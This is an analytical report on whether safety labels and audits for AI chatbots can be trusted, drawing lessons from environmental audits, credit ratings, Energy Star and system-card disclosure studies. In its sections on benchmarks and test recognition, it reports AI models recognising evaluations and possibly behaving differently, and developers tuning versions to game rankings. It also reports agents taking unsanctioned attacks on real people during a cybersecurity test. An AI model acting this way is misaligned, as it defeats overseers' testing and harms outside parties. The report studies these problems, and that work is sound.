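| Case | Lenient individual checks | Lower written standard | Clients choosing the easiest certifier |
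| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat audits | Yes, measured by back-checks | No, the law set the limits | Likely, but not measured separately |
| Exhaust tests | Yes, inferred from pass rates | No, governments set the standard | Yes, failed customers left |
| Credit ratings | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| TRUSTe | Possibly | The standard may always have been too narrow | Likely, since worse sites were more likely to have the seal |
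| Energy Star | Yes, for fake products | No | No |
| PIP | Yes, according to the courts | No | Not shown |

There is strong evidence that certifiers check leniently, reasonable evidence that clients prefer lenient certifiers, and very little evidence that certifiers lower their written standards. Credit ratings are the closest example of lowered standards because the agencies set their own criteria, but ratings could also rise because agencies apply the same criteria more leniently. Energy Star raised its requirement for refrigerators twice in the same decade that it was approving products without checking them, so a reader of its published standards would have thought the seal was getting stricter.

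Certifier drift, the gradual loosening of checks, is harder to demonstrate than leniency. Gujarat's auditors were already lenient when the researchers arrived, and nobody had measured how strict they were in 1996. The exhaust study mainly shows that leniency varies with competition. Only the credit rating studies follow the same certifiers over many years, and their findings conflict.

### What keeps checks strict

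Some certifiers do find and report faults. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied thousands of audits of working conditions in factories that supply multinational companies. Auditors reported more violations when their teams had more training and experience. They reported fewer when the same individual had audited the factory before, or when the factory paid for the audit instead of the buyer. Unlike in Gujarat, no second team checked the same factories, so the study can't show how many violations the auditors missed.

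The finding about repeat visits is a reason to rotate auditors. Gujarat already required rotation through its three-year limit, but false reporting was still widespread. Rotation can stop an auditor from becoming too friendly with a factory's managers, but if the factory chooses the replacement, the new auditor still has a reason to please them.

Concern for reputation can also discourage leniency. Even in Gujarat's usual system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Some plants apparently wanted a report that people would believe, while others wanted a cheap pass, and auditors sold both. Duflo and colleagues suggest that certifiers have more to lose from a bad reputation when there are few of them, but add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight.

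How well the threat of punishment works seems to depend heavily on the chance of being caught. Gujarat's regulator could always strike off a dishonest auditor, but it rarely had an independent reading to compare with the auditor's. In the first year of the reforms, the researchers announced back-checks without specifying any penalty for a bad result, and auditors in the reformed system still reported more pollution than those in the usual one. This suggests that certifiers are more careful when they expect somebody to repeat their measurements, even before anyone has set a penalty. It doesn't show that back-checks work without penalties, because the auditors may have expected to lose future work, and their fee no longer depended on pleasing the plant.

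## What system cards disclose, and who acts on them

No certifier has to approve an AI model's system card. System cards grew out of "model cards", which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as short statements of what a model is for and how well it performs. Until recently, publishing a system card was entirely voluntary. If developers behave like the food companies that use Health Stars, they will publish selectively, and buyers will learn little from a missing card.

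### How much developers disclose

The most thorough count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have run since 2023. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. A company earns one point for each of 100 facts it makes public about its flagship model, in a system card or anywhere else. The facts cover how the company built the model, what the model can do, what risks it poses and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Two researchers judged each fact separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information.

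The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and two other firms that sell mainly to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66. The other ten companies averaged about 30. Among the best-known developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The average in 2024 was 58, but it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 average. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 criteria unchanged, and 55 were new. Some were stricter. For example, a company could no longer earn a point just for describing its model as capable of "text generation". Every company also prepared a report for the index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, so the researchers had to search for information about the other six.

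Some of the decline probably reflects companies disclosing less. Meta and Google both prepared reports in both years and faced the same new criteria, yet Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, while Google's fell by only six points. AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used in training, which it had published a year earlier.

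The facts that matter most for a safety label were among the scarcest.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| How far test questions overlapped with the training data | 0 |

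These figures describe models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so individual companies may have changed since. Milgrom's model of a seller with many attributes predicts this pattern. Test results on an AI model's abilities help to sell it, while Wan and colleagues point out that results on its risks could help somebody sue the company.

### What the documents leave out

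Even a developer that publishes risk tests may describe them too briefly to be useful. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. It scored each from 0 to 3 for detail on seven topics, including bias, hateful content, privacy and environmental costs. A vague statement such as "We check for X" scored 1. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for studies by outsiders.

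That comparison is unfair to developers. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so those studies were bound to discuss it, while a developer's report scored zero on every topic it skipped. But an average below 1 is still low. The study also didn't cover risks such as biological weapons, to which developers now give a lot of space. A system card can be very long and still contain little useful to someone worried about bias or privacy.

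Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has become less detailed over time. The decline is clearest for environmental costs. Across all seven topics, the average fell from 0.69 in early 2024 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the next quarter. Each of these quarters had only 11 to 22 models, so a few releases can change the average substantially.

For a parent, the gaps on child safety are more worrying. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used language models to search for public documents on 50 models and score how complete they were. Tests of child safety were worth 4 points per model, and the 50 models lost 116 of the 200 available points. The gap is even larger among image and video generators. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reviewed the documents for 14 popular generators and found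 that, of those with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine and several others had no card. A parent has no way of knowing whether a company has safeguards that it doesn't describe.

How transparent a company looks depends heavily on what researchers count. Mamirov and colleagues' *Atlas* gave xAI about 80%, while the Index gave it 14 out of 100. The two studies looked at different versions of xAI's Grok model. The *Atlas* also awards 45% of its marks for risks and safety tests, while the Index spreads its points across those and training data, computing power and company policies. The *Atlas* also relied on language models to decide what counted as detailed.

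Even detailed cards are hard to compare. Across 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 different headings. Developers also score tests differently. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI scored it as having succeeded, on the cautious assumption that it could have done the task.

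Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30. OpenAI's method, which counts refusals as successes, would score it at 70%, while a developer that counted refusals as failures would report 40%. Both methods are defensible, but a label that put the two numbers side by side would make the more cautious developer's model look more dangerous.

### Releases without a card

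Developers have also been largely free to decide which releases need a card. *Lacking AI safety net, some powerful models come with trust issues* reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card in April 2025. A spokesperson said this was because it was "not a frontier model", yet it outperformed some leading models at programming.

Gallagher describes a more recent case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies. In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the watchdog that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing safety tests applied, and later said it had also run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro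 with its own system card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on the new model, which is plausible but not proven.

The behaviour of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software, depends on the tools and instructions around the model as well as on the model itself. But the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the agents in a recent index had their own system cards.

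### Whether the worst developers disclose least

We can't tell from counts of disclosure whether unsafe models are the ones with missing or thin system cards, because AI has no equivalent of food's compulsory nutrition table to compare the cards with. Companies that prepared their own reports for the Index averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25. This shows that companies willing to answer questions disclose more, but not that their models are safer.

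The indirect evidence is mixed. Some of the ten developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that companies play down or leave out topics that could make them look bad. But developers do publish bad results, as Anthropic did in its card for Fable 5.1. Gallagher reports that xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK, then a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later model scored 49%, which is a reason to watch whether more scores fall just under the limit, though one score is too few to show bunching.

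Simple unravelling doesn't fit the AI industry if the best product is the most capable one. The developers of the most capable models scored in the middle of the Index, behind two much smaller companies and IBM, whose models were much less powerful. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

### What the law requires

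Disclosure is no longer purely voluntary. In the European Union, the AI Act has set rules for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests and ask for corrections. This is a stronger check than any American law provides, but it does little for the public directly. Wan and colleagues note that developers must mainly publish a summary of their training data. Most of the other information goes to the regulator. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Martino Lena points out that the code often lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

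California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires more public disclosure. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a developer of frontier models must publish a report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified one. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, report the results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these reporting requirements with a system card that contains the same information. These large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess and limit such risks.

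However, SB 53 doesn't require an outside evaluation, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the developer's systems. The catastrophic risks the law covers are also far from a parent's concerns. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists expert help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. A developer could comply with the law without testing whether its chatbot encourages teenagers to depend on it.

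New York's RAISE Act also makes frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher criticizes both state laws for letting companies decide what the framework contains and verify it themselves. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

US Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs proposed the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in March 2026. According to congress.wiki's summary of the bill, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write rules for what companies must disclose about their largest models, including training data, abilities, limitations and safety precautions. Companies would post this information on their own websites and on a central FTC site.

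| Law | Who must disclose | What the public would see | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | Mainly a summary of training data | The AI Office, which can test models itself |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | A report on each new model and, from large developers, risk assessments and a safety framework | Nobody routinely, but the attorney general can seek penalties |
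| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A safety framework | No independent body |
| Federal bill (proposed) | Developers of the largest models, except open-source ones | Training data, abilities, limitations and safety precautions | The FTC could act against violations |

The federal bill comes closest to a labelling law, because a central site with standard fields would make comparison much easier. But its exemption for open-source models could leave out some of the developers that disclose least. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which let anyone download their models, both scored below the Index's average.

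A law that requires developers to follow their own framework also gives them a reason to weaken it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, developers did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes, and did not describe 30% even partially. They failed to clearly identify weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%).

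Language models did most of the coding for this study, and Zhu counted any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening, which raises the 75% figure. The result is still notable because there is little evidence of certifiers lowering their written standards, while AI developers, who write their own, seem to lower them fairly often. California requires a developer to publish a justification for a significant change within 30 days, but not a list of everything that changed.

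### Who uses the documents

The best-known test of whether documentation affects demand is a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues. They analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, and also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation and tracked their downloads. Weekly downloads tended to rise moderately after a card appeared. This suggests that people who choose models notice documentation, but it is only weak evidence that they respond to safety information. Most Hugging Face users are technical, and a card that explains how to run a model makes the model more useful even to someone who skips the section on risks.

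Newer evidence suggests that business customers have some influence. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers and about 23 for the two that focus on consumers. Wan and colleagues explain that businesses ask more questions because they take on the risks of the models they build on. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations are often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or are compulsory. This is consistent with customer influence, but the groups are small, and Amazon scored only 39 despite selling mainly to businesses. Better evidence would come from tracking what business customers buy after a card reports a bad result, as Houde did when refrigerators lost their Energy Star label.

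Insurers could have a similar effect. If insurance against the mistakes of a badly documented model cost more, a company would have a reason to choose another model, even if nobody there read the card. System cards could plausibly work this way, but this argument isn't evidence that they do.

Watchdogs and journalists read the cards. Without the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders would have had much less evidence to argue from when they disputed its release. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and rated it as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework then required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing the model without them. OpenAI also relied on the card in its reply. It said that the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could work independently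 for long periods, which this one had not been shown to do (Fortune, 2026).

It is less clear whether such complaints have consequences. California's attorney general, asked about the case, told Fortune only that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The following month, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of another violation, this time for not publishing promised risk assessments with its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

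Developers respond to outside graders by disclosing more. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the Index's 100 facts while taking part in it. In 2025, scores rose by almost 10 points on average after companies saw a draft. Few customers read the Index, so the companies presumably cared about their reputation with other readers. But they were improving their documents, which is much cheaper than improving a model. They can also stop cooperating, and the number of companies that prepared a report fell from 14 to 7 in a year.

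### Whether expert readers are enough

Defenders of long disclosures often argue that consumers don't need to read them as long as experts do. This works reasonably well in the stock market. Professional investors read company accounts and sell shares in companies that look weak, which lowers the price for everyone, including people who haven't read the accounts.

System cards lack that mechanism. A chatbot doesn't become cheaper when experts find a problem in its card, so the finding has to reach buyers another way, or prompt a regulator or large customer to pressure the developer. Expert criticism can be detailed. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a review that found Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, and had added a safeguard that made the model worse at advanced tasks without telling users.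 The reviewers found similar weaknesses in OpenAI's and Google's cards. A parent choosing between chatbots is unlikely to come across these findings.

Experts also read system cards on behalf of their employers. A bank's purchasing team will look for data leaks and factual errors, and if the developer fixes those, parents whose teenagers use the chatbot benefit too. But the team has little reason to ask whether the chatbot encourages lonely teenagers to talk to it instead of their friends. The developer can also give the bank a version with different safeguards, so the bank's demands may never affect the version teenagers use.

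The argument is strongest when experts turn the documents into something others can use. Yelp did this with San Francisco's hygiene scores, and diners responded, although few would have looked up an inspection report. A consumer group could do the same with the child safety pages in each developer's system card, but developers would first need to run comparable tests on the versions the public uses. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares how companies report their tests, found that some companies confirmed they had run the final round on the version they released, while others didn't mention it.

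## Do an AI model's test results describe the model people use?

Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025 with a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. The score came from an "experimental chat version", according to the launch text that the programmer Willison reproduced. People could not download that version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second and the released one 32nd. The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

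The ranks exaggerate the difference, because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores. The released model also did fairly well on an index of many tests, where Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* puts it 15th of 101 models at the time. But anyone who chose it for its Arena rank got a different model from the one Arena had ranked.

A safety grade could mislead in the same way. It could also mislead because the model recognised the test, the product changed afterwards, or the test measured something other than safety.

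### Choosing and tuning the version to be tested

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. Visitors write their own questions, so developers can't simply train a model on a fixed set of answers.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that some developers also gained an advantage by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

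Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the difference. If those are 95% margins, the best of 10 identical copies would beat the average by about 17 points, and the best of 27 by about 22.

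Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives 50 points from 20. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It argued that any larger gain has to come from a better model.

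Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck. But "better" here means that voters prefer the answers, perhaps for their length and emoticons. Singh and colleagues also trained a model with varying shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test designed to resemble Arena, with little benefit on other tasks. An AI judge scored that test, as Arena pointed out, so the gain in real votes could be smaller. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

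The rules are now stricter. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) made some scores provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena (2026) requires developers who want a model listed before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. Developers can still test several versions privately without publishing the scores, a practice Singh and colleagues wanted to end.

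Meta denied training on test questions. In January 2026 its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had little to do with the project, but his account fits what outsiders had already found.

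The closest product example is carmakers taping over seams before a fuel test. The comparison is imperfect because nobody wants to drive a taped-up car, whereas Arena's voters liked the tuned answers and Meta could have released that version. Training for a safety test might also make a model safer, but only in conversations that resemble the test. ImpactBench lets anyone read the transcripts behind its grades, which makes the grades easier to check but also easier to train for.

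### When a model recognises the test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed the models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means the model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

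This shows what models can do when asked, but not how often they think about tests unprompted. Developers' system cards provide some evidence on that. In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to say it is being tested.

Counting how often a model says it is being tested misses any test it recognises without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied internally distinguished test prompts from real ones. It also notes that developers use different measures, so buyers can't easily compare one company's figures with another's.

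The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. These findings are compatible because models do not always mention it when they recognise a test.

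Test recognition also makes it harder to tell whether a newer model has improved. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, examines why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack. If a later model attacked less often in the same test but recognised it as a test more often, the improvement might not carry over to real use.

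The recognition rate affects how much a safety score can show about ordinary use. Suppose a model passes 95 of 100 safety tests and recognises 80 of them as tests. If it passed all 80, it passed only 15 of the other 20, so its pass rate in ordinary use could be as low as 75%. If it recognised 95 of the tests, it could have passed all of those and failed the other five, so it might fail every time it thought a conversation was real. These are worst cases, not estimates, but they support Li and colleagues' advice to publish recognition scores beside safety results. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

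Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can develop the ability to recognise tests through ordinary training, without anyone intending it. This ability tends to grow with the model's size. A law against deliberate cheating would therefore not solve the problem, and developers have no separate piece of software to delete. Volkswagen's software always made the car look cleaner, whereas a model that detects a test might behave worse than it does in normal use, because nothing real is at stake.

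### When the product changes after the test

A chatbot combines a model with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), filters and tools such as web search. The company can change any of these after a test. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name, and Willison (2025) complained that the release notes were a single tweet. The tweet listed four improvements, including better coding and fewer emojis, but none concerned safety, so a parent could not have known whether an earlier safety grade still applied.

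The tested version can also differ from the product on the day of release. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5 would behave similarly because both use the same underlying model. That inference is reasonable for the model's general tendencies, but the assessment can't show how well Fable's additional safeguards work. AISI tests models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet to find out what they could do. A consumer label based on such a test could make the ordinary product look more dangerous than it is.

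Internet-connected cameras are the older product most similar to AI models, but a tester can easily recheck the basics on a camera's security label, such as its default password, after an update. A language model is harder to recheck because changing it can affect unrelated behaviour. For example, training that improves its coding might also alter how it responds to a lonely teenager, and the developer may not find out without repeating the tests.

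A label should therefore give the model version, the system prompt or its version number, the filters and the tools, as well as the product's name. Otherwise, two testers could correctly report different results for chatbots with the same name.

### Whether safety tests measure safety

Even a test run on the same version people use can measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

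The table shows some of the correlations. A positive number means more capable models looked safer, and a negative number means they looked less safe.

| What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| Better knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| More equal treatment by age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| More resistance to human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
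| Less sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Less knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. A developer could improve its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

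The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of scoring calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and the other had a 20.1% correlation. A label that listed "calibration" without naming the formula could mostly show how often the model was right.

A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful to buyers. If a more capable model gives a student fewer false answers, it is a safer homework helper in that respect, even if its developer did no special safety work. But a single grade could mislead buyers by including the benefits that grow with capability and leaving out the harms that grow with it. A grade based on the first two rows of the table would favour the most capable models, while one based on the last two would favour the least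 capable.

The Energy Star seal has a similar weakness, since each refrigerator is compared with the standard for its type. A safety score adjusted for capability would likewise show which developers did extra safety work, but not necessarily which model is safest for a child. The two cases differ because electricity use is measured in a single unit, while testers have no common unit for combining a model's flattery with its knowledge of biological weapons.

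The models in *Safetywashing* are old, and these patterns can change. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, so more capable models aren't necessarily more sycophantic. But Sonnet 5 is also slightly more likely to be excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A label based only on sycophancy tests would show the improvement but not the new problem.

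Researchers could follow users over time to check whether benchmarks predict harm, much as they compared restaurant grades with hospital admissions. That would be harder for chatbots, because hospitals count cases of food poisoning but nobody routinely counts teenagers who have become too dependent on a chatbot.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Private test sets** prevent developers from training directly on the questions, because developers can't see them. In the Arena training experiment, practice on similar material doubled the model's win rate on the target test with little benefit elsewhere, which supports keeping tests private. But Singh and colleagues point out that developers who run their models on their own servers receive every question that Arena sends. A test may therefore be private only the first time it is used, unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions.

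New questions don't fully solve the problem either. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can be overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on Arena. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test, so buyers have to trust whoever runs it, which may be harder if the tester depends on developers for income. LMArena began selling evaluations to companies, including AI developers, in September 2025.

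Incident records can reveal problems that planned tests missed. Anthropic says the less favourable risk rating in its Fable 5.1 card reflects recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Incidents can therefore change a developer's rating, but these occurred during testing, not in ordinary use.

A label for an everyday chatbot would need to give the number of conversations as well as the number of incidents. Fifty serious complaints in 100,000 conversations is one in 2,000, while fifty in 100 million is one in 2 million. Developers hold the conversation records, and many users never complain, so an outside tester can't calculate a reliable rate from public reports alone.

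Testers can also make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. One method, proposed by OpenAI researchers, removes the chatbot's last reply and has the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tried replacing up to nine messages, but how much the conversation looked like a test still depended on which company's model had written the original. Tests built this way may therefore give a biased measure of whether a model recognizes that it is being tested.

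Judd and McGregor propose automated tests that update a label as new results arrive. One test would give a hiring system résumés that are identical except for the names, which are associated with different ethnic groups, and compare the scores. A test for a specific hazard like this is easier to repeat than a test of whether a system is "fair".

Repeat tests must be large enough to detect a change. If harmful replies rise from 2% to 4% after an update, a tester needs about 1,140 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. ImpactBench has six conversations per model for each behaviour. Six may be enough for a broad average over hundreds of behaviours, but not for tracking one of them. Even a large repeat test can be misleading if both versions recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes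 a method for detecting changes in a model's tendencies, but calls this evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

A one-year label issued with the system card for Fable 5 would have had seven months left when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. It makes more sense for a label to expire when the product changes significantly or on a set date, whichever comes first.

Arena already uses a similar rule for its preliminary scores, but it gets new votes continuously from volunteers, while safety tests cost money and take time. If retesting took two weeks and a company changed its system prompt every week, its label would always be provisional. The scheme would have to define which changes require a new test, and Singapore's card currently leaves that decision largely to the company.

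## The bodies being set up to check AI models

Someone other than a chatbot's developer should decide when a changed version needs a new test. In 2026, AI companies and governments began setting up, or at least announced, organisations that could do this. The research on certifiers suggests asking five questions about each: who pays, who picks the assessor, what the assessor can see, who can withhold the findings, and what happens after a failure.

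### A standards authority run by the companies

The largest plan grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It called for an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces the rules for US stockbrokers. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

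Under Hassabis's plan, AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would look for signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own, which developers could not see in advance.

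Only models that score high enough on capability benchmarks would count as "frontier", and all others would be exempt. Developers might therefore aim to score just below the cutoff, which is easy because a model only has to get a few more questions wrong. Hassabis expects the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" to make developers want to qualify. He may well be right while the review is voluntary, but prestige would be a weaker incentive once failing the review meant losing the American market.

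The plan no longer includes government oversight. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee their work, so an AI self-regulator with legal force would probably have to be placed under a financial regulator or wait for a new law. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The three companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that breaks those standards.

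The industry is divided over the July proposal. *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who welcomed it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, but the worry is reasonable, because a body run by three large developers could be lenient about faults they share and require paperwork that only large firms can afford.

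### Auditors under the White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

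The companies agreed dates for this in December. By the end of the month each is to have formed the internal team, hired the auditor and announced a timetable for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is also odd that a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have standards to audit against. Each company writes its own standards, so clean reports on different companies won't be comparable.

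It isn't quite clear what the auditors will audit. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will monitor "model safety". Under the Accord itself, they will assess whether the controls work. That is closer to what TÜV Rheinland did at the breast implant maker PIP, where it checked the manufacturer's procedures and not the implants. Controls can work as designed and still miss harms they weren't designed to catch.

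The four layers include no duty to publish anything and no penalty. Trump called the Accord morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

### Assessors inside the companies

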